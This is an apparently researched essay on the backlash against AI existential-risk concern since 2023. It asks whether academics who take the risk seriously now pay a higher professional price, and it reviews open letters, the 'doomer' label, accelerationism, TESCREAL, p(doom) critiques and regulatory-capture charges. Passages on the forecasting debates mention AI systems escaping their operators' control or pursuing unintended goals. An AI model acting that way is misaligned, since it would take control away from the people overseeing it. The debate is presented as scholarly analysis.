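# The backlash against AI existential-risk concern after 2023 and its cost to academics

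## What academics gained in 2023 and how a loss would show

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that it causes human extinction or permanently and severely disempowers humanity. Philosophers and a small circle of computer scientists had argued about it for about twenty years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the spring of 2023, several of the best-known scientists in the field said publicly that they took the risk seriously, and the subject became respectable. A backlash began in late 2023. Critics called the worried researchers "doomers", accused AI companies of using talk of extinction to get regulation that suited them, and published manifestos for building AI faster. By the time governments met for an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, they had shifted their focus from safety towards adoption.

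Politics can turn against concern about existential risk without any professor losing a grant or a colleague's respect. Whether taking the risk seriously hurts academics professionally more now than in 2023 is therefore a separate question, and the answer depends on their standing before politics turned.

### Before 2023

Until quite recently, most academics wrote off researchers who worked on existential risk as "very fringe", recalls David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Their field, usually called *AI safety*, had no conference of its own, according to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), though large AI conferences regularly held workshops on it. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a paper that argues against the sceptics, says the field grew up outside universities because most mainstream AI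 researchers doubted the danger. But some researchers outside the field did take the Risk seriously. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed 327 active authors in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022. Of those who took a side, 36 per cent found it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The respondents made up only about 5 per cent of the eligible authors, and Americans were heavily overrepresented. Still, a sizeable minority seems to have held the worry before ChatGPT existed.

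### Three events in the spring of 2023

The change began with an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories refused. The letter is dated 22 March, and more than 1,100 people had signed it by 29 March, when Fortune (2023) covered it. They warned of propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and loss of control over civilisation. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and one of the most prominent signatories, told WNYC Studios he signed because AI could disrupt democracies in the short term and people could lose control of it in the years after. A professor could sign out of worry about disinformation alone, so a signature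 is poor evidence of believing that AI could cause human extinction.

Most signatories of the letter calling for a six-month pause did not have much to lose. The Future of Life Institute published a selection of prominent signatories on 5 May 2023, which includes eleven emeritus professors and four assistant professors. Because the Institute chose the names for prominence, the ratio cannot show who was willing to risk signing, but it does show that the letter drew its authority from people with chairs, prizes or pensions. The letter had 27,565 signatures by that date and 31,810 in a copy from August 2026. The slow growth is weak evidence of a backlash, since a call for a six-month pause loses its point after six months.

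Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI systems, did not sign the first letter. Nor did he sign a second, in which 19 current and former leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an academic society, warned of AI's risks. Metz, who broke the story of his departure from Google in the New York Times, reported that Hinton had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had quit. Hinton announced on 1 May 2023 that he had left. He used to think that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but "I have suddenly switched my views," he said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023). CNN reported from his tweet that he left so that he could speak freely, not to attack Google. Brown added in an article for MIT Sloan that he also left partly because of his age, which was 75.

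Hinton's case is weaker evidence about universities than its fame suggests. He had kept quiet for the sake of a corporate employer, and as an emeritus professor at Toronto he had no academic post left to lose. Metz also noted that many experts, including many of Hinton's students and colleagues, still called the threat hypothetical.

Four weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." In the preamble to the *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers wrote that experts could find it "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. They wanted to remove that obstacle and create common knowledge, which meant that each worried expert would know that the others worried too, and that they all knew this of one another. The organisers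 were trying to reduce the reputational cost of voicing these concerns.

The statement is short because of that aim. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the New York Times that 22 words could unite experts who disagreed about the particular dangers and remedies, whereas a menu of 30 interventions "dilutes the message". Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, also reports that he called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had until then shared their concerns only in private. Hendrycks said that people even inside the field wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers".

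More than 350 people had signed the extinction statement when it was released. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Bengio, then the two most cited computer scientists, the researchers who wrote the standard textbook on AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader from Meta signed, and the obvious absentee was its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award (computing's highest prize) with Hinton and Bengio. The published list also includes four less famous signatories, assistant professors at Princeton, Stanford, Edinburgh and Tsinghua. Because assistant professors still need their seniors' approval, their signatures are better evidence than any emeritus professor's that the statement had become fairly safe to sign.

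The statement on extinction risk gave academics cover to express concern, but it did not establish agreement among them. It contains no probability, no account of how extinction would come about and no policy, so a researcher who put the chance at one per cent could sign it in good conscience. It also drew criticism from the first day. On 30 May, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Goudarzi (2023) quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias. (Two months earlier, the pause letter had cited a paper of Bender's as part of its evidence that AI poses profound risks.) Comparing today's hostility with a supposedly friendly 2023 therefore uses the wrong baseline.

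### Terms

Much of the later quarrel has been over labels, and several of them have a loose everyday use. They have these meanings here:

- *Reputational cost*: a loss of standing, posts, funding or influence that a researcher suffers for taking a position or topic seriously.
- *Doomer*: a mostly pejorative label for people who think AI may cause human extinction, whatever probability they give.
- *p(doom)*: a person's stated probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparable catastrophe.
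- *Accelerationism* (e/acc): the view that people should develop AI as fast as possible and that slowing it does harm.
- *Regulatory capture*: the shaping of regulation by firms so that it serves them, for example by shutting out competitors.
- *AI ethics*: research on present harms of AI such as discrimination, surveillance and labour exploitation.
- *Effective altruism*: a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has funded much research on existential risk.
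- *Frontier AI*: the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

Research on *AI safety* is harder to count because researchers use the term in two ways. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe a simple and appealing definition that covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) objects that recent discussion has narrowed the term to existential risk, which makes researchers uncomfortable if they work on safe systems but do not share that concern. The choice of definition changes the numbers a great deal. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research*, safety made up about 2 per cent of AI research between 2017 and 2022 and grew by 315 per cent over those years. The Observatory wrote its own definition because there was no accepted one, and its count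 includes work on algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning. A count this broad could rise sharply without any increase in papers on extinction.

Taking the risk seriously does not require a high p(doom). In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77 per cent of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them held both views.

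### Who can make an academic pay

In daily life, academics depend most on their peers, who referee papers, sit on hiring committees and choose whom to invite. Disagreement alone does them no harm. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio describes the dispute over existential risk as one among rational colleagues with shared values. Harm begins when a referee or a committee marks someone down for the topic. It can also occur without anyone acting against a researcher. Michael and colleagues point out that an early-career researcher may avoid a subject she thinks important because she expects the community not to value it and reviewers to reject it.

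Universities and funders, which control posts and money, do not always favor the same research as an academic's peers. Transformer reports that US federal agencies have limited interest in research on alignment, the work of making AI act according to human values. Donors with ties to effective altruism fill much of the funding gap. One of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups that work on transformative AI, including universities. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. An academic with such a donor can continue this research even if government agencies are not interested, though depending on a small set of donors may itself make colleagues suspicious.

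Governments decide which scientists advise them and what public research money is for. If a minister loses interest in extinction risk, the researchers who warned of it lose influence and perhaps a grant programme, but the minister cannot take away their professorships. The press can make a scientist look foolish to people who will never read his papers. Bengio complained that the BBC, in a headline of 31 May 2023, reported that he felt "lost" over his life's work, which he says he never told anyone. The wider public may be more sympathetic. In its press release, the Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, although the Center had an obvious interest in choosing that poll.

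These four audiences judge by different standards and can withhold different things, so hostility in one may not spread to the others. Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher, told Transformer that academics used to view the field with suspicion, as if its members were recruiting for a religion. She now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" with no shortage of students. This change came in the same years that governments became less enthusiastic. Hostility can still spread between audiences, because professors sit on grant panels, ministries finance research councils, and politicians read newspapers. But a claim that a hostile speech or column has hurt academics needs evidence for each step between it and the harm, such as a lost post.

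### What a higher cost would predict

If voicing concern about existential risk has done academics more harm since 2024, they should report at least as much concern as before in anonymous surveys but sign fewer public statements and publish less on the subject. Repeating the 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues could help test this. It asked researchers what they believed and what share of their peers they thought would agree. In that survey, 58 per cent said that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) should be a significant priority for the field, and respondents guessed the split fairly accurately. If researchers now guessed far too low, that would suggest their peers were keeping quiet. If private belief and public endorsement had both fallen, it would be more likely that critics had persuaded researchers than punished them.

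If the backlash has harmed academics, papers and university posts on existential risk should have become scarcer relative to AI research as a whole. But they could also become scarcer because researchers leave for industry, without any stigma being involved. Companies have the computing power and the models, and Transformer puts the average doctoral stipend in computer science at roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Growth in posts and student numbers would be evidence against increasing harm, provided that the work is on catastrophic risks and not just labelled that way.

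If the backlash harmed academics, funders should have withdrawn money because of the subject. A programme that ended while neighbouring AI programmes grew would suggest this, but a cut to every department would not. Researchers should also have begun to disown the label, calling the same work "security" or "reliability" and denying that they are doomers. Such renaming would be evidence that using the label had become harmful. If the work itself kept its full funding, that would be evidence against a penalty on the topic, as would new institutes and professorships with "AI safety" in the title.

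Documented punishments would be the most direct sign that work on AI existential risk now does more harm to academics' careers. Their absence would be weaker evidence, because researchers who avoid the subject leave no cases to document. The strongest evidence against an increase would come from untenured academics. If they sign public statements, publish and find posts in this field at least as readily as in 2023, the harm has not increased for them, whatever columnists write. The comparison has to be with 2023 because academics could have lost some of what they gained that spring and still be much better off than in 2021.

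### Timeline, March 2023 to December 2026

- 22 March 2023: the Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter.
- 1 May 2023: Hinton announces that he has left Google.
- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction.
- November 2023: governments hold the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England.
- Late 2023: critics take up the "doomer" label, the charge of regulatory capture and accelerationist manifestos.
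- 14 February 2024: the Future of Life Institute and The Elders, a group of former statesmen, urge world leaders to act on existential threats, AI among them.
- February 2025: governments at the Paris summit put adoption ahead of safety.
- 22 September 2025: the Future of Life Institute dates its call for a prohibition on superintelligence, which had 134,015 signatures by August 2026.
- 24 March 2026: a broad coalition issues the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which demands that AI serve people and not replace them.
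- Summer to December 2026: the extinction debate returns to the front pages.

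## Published attacks: the doomer label, accelerationism and critics within universities

Critics of extinction warnings can attack the argument, the motives of the people who give the warning, or the people themselves. The choice matters particularly to academics. They are used to disagreement, but a reputation for bad faith or fanaticism does more damage because it can affect hiring and grant decisions in which nobody discusses the argument.

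### What the word "doomer" does

The word "doomer" had reached headlines by November 2023, when TheWrap published *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*. The writer reported that several prominent AI researchers had begun to push back hard. Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, two of the best known, accused AI companies of stoking fear to win favourable regulation. The writer also granted that the doomers might hold their views in good faith, while alleging that other people were exploiting them. Headlines like this one show when the word was in use, but only a yearly count across newspapers could show how common it became.

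"Doomer" describes a mood, so it covers people who agree on very little. Many of them would rather call themselves advocates of AI safety, according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces a set of interviews with Hinton, Bengio and others. Their estimates of the risk differ widely. In September 2026 a political scientist collected some of them for Hegemon's *We're all going to die?*: 10 per cent from a research lead at Anthropic, 10 to 20 from Hinton, and, from two people who run AI companies, 20 from Elon Musk and 10 to 25 from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

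People called doomers differ even more in the policies they support. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called "AI Panic", uses "doomer" freely in Techdirt's *2024* (2024). She applies it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and to supporters of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests and made developers legally liable. A researcher who puts the risk at 3 per cent and wants more money to study it can get the same label as someone who wants to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and then has to explain that she does not favour airstrikes before she can talk about testing.

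The label also lets critics treat evidence against the boldest forecasts as evidence against everyone concerned about AI risk. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI czar, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and his colleague Sriram Krishnan said events had disproved the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI). A weak model does count against predictions of AGI within a year or two, but it is little evidence against a professor's view that AGI will arrive in thirty years and be dangerous. Two academic sceptics, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that readers whom GPT-5 had nudged towards the sceptics' view might not have understood it. Sacks was also hasty. A year later OpenAI was claiming to have reached AGI, though the commentary in GZERO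 Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* disputes this.

### Accelerationism in its own words

The best-known accelerationist text is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies. Andreessen argues that economic growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Because rich countries are losing population and resources are limited, he concludes that lasting growth has to come from technology, which markets turn into lower prices and abundance. He defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", and he gives AI a special place because he thinks more intelligence improves everything else.

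Andreessen argues that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He concludes that slowing AI lets people die whom it would have saved, and he calls this "a form of murder".

Andreessen's claim leaves out the lives that a delay might save. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of a world population of about 8 billion. Suppose, very generously to Andreessen, that advanced AI would prevent every one of those deaths from the day it arrived. A year's delay would then mean 60 million more deaths. Even counting only people alive today, the delay would still save more lives on average than it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Andreessen's conclusion holds only if delay reduces the risk by less than that, and he offers no argument that it would. Bengio made much the same objection in July 2024,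 in an essay on arguments against taking AI safety seriously. He accepted that AI might bring enormous medical benefits, but replied that it is worth waiting somewhat longer for a cure to avoid gambling with everyone's life. An accelerationist could answer that nobody knows whether a year's delay would lower the risk at all, which is a better argument than the one in the manifesto.

Andreessen's list of enemies bears most directly on academics. He writes that his enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". He describes a six-decade campaign of demoralisation against technology, conducted under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics", and says that many of the ideas behind it derive from Communism. He also names the "ivory tower" as an enemy and calls its experts delusional, unelected and unaccountable. By the end he drops the distinction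 between ideas and people and diagnoses those who hold the ideas with *ressentiment*, a mix of bitterness and rage that he says gives them mistaken values. The day after publication, Fortune (2023) described the essay as largely concerned with bashing ideological opponents.

In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", Andreessen puts existential risk and tech ethics on the same list, although researchers in the two fields have often criticised each other since 2023. He does not seem to care about the difference. The manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints", which opens with @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, two pseudonymous accounts that popularised the name "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. The list also includes Bertrand Russell, even though he warned in 1955, with Albert Einstein, that nuclear weapons might end the human race.

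A manifesto like this can have considerable influence in Washington or among investors. It probably does a professor little harm within her university, because her colleagues are academics too and are unlikely to trust a venture capitalist's judgment about which of them is delusional.

### Critics who trace the worry to an ideology

Some of the harshest criticism of academics concerned about existential risk has come from colleagues, who can do them more harm than investors can. In 2023 the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL, and in 2024 they published a paper on it. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are movements that hope technology will take humanity beyond its present limits. Longtermism is the view that people in the far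 future should weigh heavily in what we do now. The 2024 paper's subtitle links eugenics with the promise of utopia through AI. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), researchers in Switzerland and Germany, describe the paper as a map of the ideological origins of talk about existential risk.

An account of where a belief came from can explain why certain donors paid for certain research, but it can't settle whether people could lose control of an AI system. The account also fits some of the most prominent people badly. Hinton and Bengio spent their careers on neural networks and began to warn about extinction late, so they are hard to see as products of extropianism. The acronym fits Andreessen, who looks forward to 50 billion people and the settlement of other planets, better than it fits an assistant professor in Edinburgh who signed a one-sentence statement about extinction.

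Still, TESCREAL may be the most dangerous of the attacks from within universities for a junior academic. A colleague who believes that a research topic descends from eugenics has a reason to vote against it without reading the research. By October 2026 the acronym had reached Felix, the student newspaper of Imperial College London, where Mathur (2026) used it in *P(doom)* to explain Silicon Valley to undergraduates. He was inclined to believe that Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic and a funder of safety work, was sincere in his fear, but suspected the wider pro-regulation camp of wanting a say in decisions.

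In *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna attack AI boosters and doomers together, arguing that they are alike in insisting on the technology's awesome power. Philip Ball argues along similar lines in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (autumn 2026). He thinks the industry has taught the public to regard its engineers as geniuses whose creations must be dangerous. He also quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In his account, journalists are awed by industry insiders of either kind and leave critics in a "sceptics box". If he is right, academics who dismissed extinction risk were the ones struggling to be heard at the time.

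### Critics of the forecasts

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, keep almost entirely to the argument. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they expect people and organisations to stay in control of AI, and that control to make up a growing share of human work. They call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. On their view, accidents, misuse and misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that their makers did not intend) call for different remedies than they would if AI were like a rival species. They admit that they cannot be certain and claim only to describe the median outcome.

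The main dispute is whether greater intelligence could let a system escape the control of the organisations that run it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply from forecasters who expect rapid change. They deny that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that control without alignment is enough for safety, but they thank Narayanan and Kapoor for the effort they put into a series of debates. In November 2025, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) set out where the two camps agreed, for example on independent audits and transparency from developers. Academic disagreement worked as it should here, and there is little sign that it harmed anyone's reputation.

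Narayanan and Kapoor are more severe about p(doom). They first published their case in 2024 and reposted it more than two years later as AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. A forecaster, they argue, can defend a probability to a sceptic in only three ways:

- *From past cases.* An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Extinction by AI has no similar cases. The extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution tell us nothing about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
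- *From a theory.* Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids, partly because asteroids are a purely physical system. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and society will develop.
- *From personal judgement.* A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and a hunch with a percentage sign is not one. A ban on the open release of AI models, for instance, would cost companies and users something now.

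In the new preface, they write that the 2026 estimates are no more rigorous than those from 2024, and that forecasters mislead without intending to. They also blame the culture of p(doom) for crowding out a broader conception of safety.

Worried scientists concede much of this. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that 10 per cent was "not unreasonable" but that nobody knew how to give a sensible estimate (Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). Harford also describes a project, involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, that tries to get round the lack of past cases. In it, AI systems forecast smaller AI disasters as well as huge ones, starting from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage. People can check the forecasts of smaller disasters, which may help them judge how far to trust the forecasts of huge ones. The systems currently put the chance that AI kills roughly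 a billion people below 0.5 per cent by 2030 and below 5 per cent by 2050.

If no estimate of the risk is reliable, a confident 1 per cent is as groundless as a confident 50. The calculation about a year's delay is unreliable too, because nobody can measure how much a delay would reduce the risk. The disagreement is then about what governments should do when they cannot calculate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people. The political scientist at Hegemon accepts that the percentages only express degrees of confidence, but thinks even minuscule odds deserve discussion when the consequences are so large. Some critics compare the worry to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite loss overrides everything else. Bengio replied in a 2024 essay that the chances are not tiny, but his reply relies on expert estimates, which Narayanan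 and Kapoor distrust.

Scepticism has not hurt Narayanan and Kapoor at Princeton. They say that their 2025 essay quickly became the most influential thing either had done, and they are turning it into a book. AlgorithmWatch, a civil-society group, has taken a comparable position. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but object to analytic weaknesses in the case for extreme scenarios.

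### A review of 81 papers

Bareis and colleagues direct their criticism at academics. In September 2024 they searched two databases of scholarly publications, Scopus and Web of Science, for work on AI and existential risk. They found 233 items and kept 81 after removing duplicates and irrelevant papers. At least two of the three authors read each of the 81.

The reviewers found that many of the papers define AI by comparison with humans, or assume without evidence that machines will become conscious. Many calculate probabilities and dates, which the reviewers think makes guesses look objective. Almost none discuss what an uncontrollable AI would need in the physical world, such as chips, data centres, money and political support. The reviewers detect an "almost messianic confidence" in some papers. They credit exceptions, including the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that hardware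 and physics will limit AI growth.

The complaint about missing material conditions seems the strongest, because an author could easily have mentioned chips and did not. The others are harder to assess. The reviewers call probability estimates "very widespread" without saying how many of the 81 papers contain one. They also note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, so a sample of indexed papers misses much of what researchers worried about existential risk have written. The search ended in September 2024, so it also misses their later work.

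The introduction is weaker than the analysis. In it, the reviewers accuse influential figures of "strategic opportunism" and place Andreessen among the longtermists who have spread alarm about AI. They also say that his ties to Vice President JD Vance helped bring existential risk into the centre of American policymaking. But Andreessen's own manifesto lists "existential risk" as a name for the campaign he is fighting. The reviewers' peer-reviewed article thus makes the same mistake as the label "doomer", which is to lump different opponents together.

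The review may still hurt the researchers who wrote the 81 papers, since future referees may read it. But the reviewers also explain that universities use these databases when they recruit staff and seek funding. Researchers on existential risk had therefore been publishing in venues that count towards an academic career.

Philosophers have also begun to examine the critics' arguments. In 2025 Torben Swoboda and co-authors reconstructed three popular objections to the existential-risk view: the argument that it distracts from present harms, the argument from human frailty, and the argument that people will still be able to intervene at certain checkpoints. They did so because sceptics had mostly made their case in popular media, and academic work had seldom treated it rigorously.

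### Did the alarm of 2023 cause the backlash?

Weiss-Blatt argues in her Techdirt article that the mood turned because the panic peaked and then backfired. In her account, doomers frighten people, fear builds support for strict rules, and those who listened come to regret it. Her first example is the EU's AI Act. European negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, and within a year its lead author, Gabriele Mazzini, said they had perhaps set the bar too high. Her second is California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed after startups and academics formed a coalition against it.

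Europe's AI Act and California's SB 1047 may have fed the backlash but cannot have started it. Andreessen published his manifesto in October 2023 and TheWrap announced the "blowback" in November, before Europe had a deal on the act and before anyone had introduced the Californian bill. The alarm also did little to produce the AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the warnings of 2023 could at most have shaped its later additions on general-purpose models. As evidence, she cites OpenAI's Sam Altman, who mentioned regulation when the company could not offer its video generator in Europe, but she notes in a footnote that he probably meant a mixture that included older rules on data protection and digital markets. In California, companies that faced new liability had good reason to fight the bill, whatever its supporters said about extinction.

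So she has shown little more than a sequence of events. To show a cause she would need, for example, legislators who say that talk of doom turned them against a bill, or two bills with similar burdens, only one of which was promoted as a way to prevent human extinction. It is plausible that the doomers' influence provoked opposition, since TheWrap reports that researchers began to push back after watching them shape public debate. But almost every successful campaign provokes opposition, so this does not show that the doomers overreached.

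Some people who share the worry think its advocates brought failure on themselves. In Shapira's *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, the economist Noah Smith, who had just raised his own estimate of the probability of doom, tells Shapira that the record of people like him and Yudkowsky in getting safety policy adopted "is nil". He says they talk to Washington as if it were an internet forum. His complaint is hard to reconcile with Weiss-Blatt's view that the doomers swayed Congress and Brussels so strongly that people revolted.

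Her article also shows how quickly an attack can move from one target to another. It begins with failed predictions and proposals to restrict existing models, then cites an estimate that effective altruism has put 1.6 billion dollars into the field. Weiss-Blatt next quotes the head of Shopify, who says that AI doomerism is recruiting "like all cults", and she warns that some believers are toying with the idea of killing AI developers. The funding raises a fair question about who set the agenda, but it doesn't show that the recipients disbelieve what they say. If a financial interest were disqualifying, it would also disqualify Andreessen, who profits if AI companies grow.

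### The attacks of autumn 2026

Weiss-Blatt wrote at the end of 2024 that the panic had subsided. It returned in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10 per cent. By October Harford was calling p(doom) "suddenly mainstream".

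Many of the replies addressed the argument for extinction risk. In the Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research institute, called extinction forecasts "prophecies" that all rest on untestable assumptions. He and his colleagues had examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering as routes to extinction. The columnist took their study as a reason to worry about the people behind the machines instead of the machines. Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal, who disclaim any expertise in AI, read the same study differently. They say that RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war only because the world has too few warheads, though such a war would still kill hundreds of millions, and that it found extinction through geoengineering plausible. They conclude that extinction is the wrong standard for judging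 AI safety.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* dates the first popular fear that technology would end civilisation to the years after the First World War, and follows it through overpopulation and global warming to AI. Civilisation has not ended, so people seem to predict apocalypses more often than they happen. The writer admits that each prediction deserves its own assessment. Another problem with the track record is that survivors can only ever see failed predictions of extinction, since a correct one would leave nobody to record it.

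The critics contradicted each other about motives. The writer in GZERO Media pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares and gained from making their models sound all-powerful. On the right, a Daily Wire headline, *Only a few people win from AI hysteria. Everyone else loses*, made a similar charge, and Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* reports that mostly left-leaning critics were dismissing the warnings as a scare tactic. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* replied that calls for a pause are bad for a company about to sell shares, and that if the warnings were marketing, they were "a massive failure". Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, concluded from talking to people close to the companies that their belief in such futures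 is real. In November, after Anthropic's shares had begun trading, The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) still left open whether the worried experts were wrong, exaggerating for relevance or funding, or right.

Personal attacks also became common. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects Coxon's forecast but defends him against what Marcus calls attempts to assassinate his character. People had lied about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and cast him, without real evidence, as a Democratic operative. In October, Zvi claimed in his newsletter *AI #189* that personal attacks had become the main strategy against AI safety, with effective altruism as the chief target. (Alexander makes a similar charge in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, though Pinker denies it.) Zvi is on the worried side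 of the debate, but his claim has some support. According to Mathur, an X account linked to the Pentagon posted on 16 September that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country".

Most of this personal hostility had targets outside universities. Coxon worked for a company, and effective altruism is a movement with donors and charities. Of the four "panic agents" whom Weiss-Blatt profiles, only Max Tegmark is a professor, and she introduces him through the Future of Life Institute. With TESCREAL as the main exception, critics of academics' work mostly attacked its arguments rather than the academics themselves. The texts show that investors, officials, columnists and some scholars are hostile, sometimes viciously so. They don't show whether a department then turned down a candidate or a panel rejected a proposal. The only remark about careers in the pieces from that autumn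 concerns company employees, and it describes benefits rather than harm. According to Big Technology, speaking out against AI companies can bring podcast appearances, book deals and jobs.

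## The regulatory-capture accusation tested against lobbying records

Companies that lobby the California legislature leave a record of their letters, registered lobbyists and official positions, so anyone can check the charge that the AI industry uses talk of extinction to get regulation that suits it. The records show which laws a company wanted, but not what its executives believe about AI.

### How a warning could become a barrier

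According to the accusation, when prominent people warn that AI could cause extinction, legislators respond by requiring licences or by imposing duties on any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power (a compute threshold). These duties bring costs, such as lawyers, audits and security staff, that hardly vary with a company's size, so only large companies can afford them. Developers of open-source models, which anyone may download and modify, also cannot supervise how strangers use a model after its release, so a law that makes them responsible for that use may stop them from releasing it at all.

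A compute threshold can protect small firms or shut them out, depending on where legislators set it. Suppose compliance costs 2 million dollars per model. That is 0.2 per cent of a billion-dollar training budget, but half the budget of a startup that spends 4 million. If the law exempts every model that costs less than 100 million dollars to train, the startup pays nothing, and no company pays more than 2 per cent of a model's training budget.

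Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* (2026), a partisan newsletter, cites the Chicago meatpackers as a precedent. The big packers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets to them. In 1906 they fought mainly over who would pay for it. The Treasury kept paying the inspectors, while smaller competitors had to meet the federal requirements too. The episode shows that large firms can profit from regulation. It gives no reason to think the danger was invented, since an industry can capture the regulation of a real danger.

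### The accusations of autumn 2023

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain and an adjunct professor at Stanford, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that large firms which would rather not compete with open source were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He said lobbyists used this fear as a weapon. According to Business Insider, he worried that this fear would lead to licensing, which could crush innovation. He did not object to all regulation and said any necessary rules should be thoughtful.

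Yann LeCun wrote on X that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, were lobbying on a massive scale and attempting regulatory capture. He was gentler with his fellow scientists. According to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight after one said* (2023), he told Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models.

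Ng's charge is true only if companies spread a fear they do not hold, or at least exaggerate it. LeCun's charge against Hinton and Bengio could be true even if nobody lied, because lobbyists can use what professors sincerely say. LeCun wavered between the two charges. In a post quoted by VentureBeat, he praised his employer, Meta, as at least one big company "not lying about AI existential risk", then added that he had not accused anyone of lying and that some of the tech leaders were genuinely worried but wrong.

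Hinton replied that the conspiracy theory did not fit his own case, since he had left Google to speak freely. This is a good answer to Ng but not to LeCun, because someone can be independent of Google and still be useful to it. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of what LeCun had said and that DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture. His denial is weak evidence, because he would have said the same if DeepMind were seeking it.

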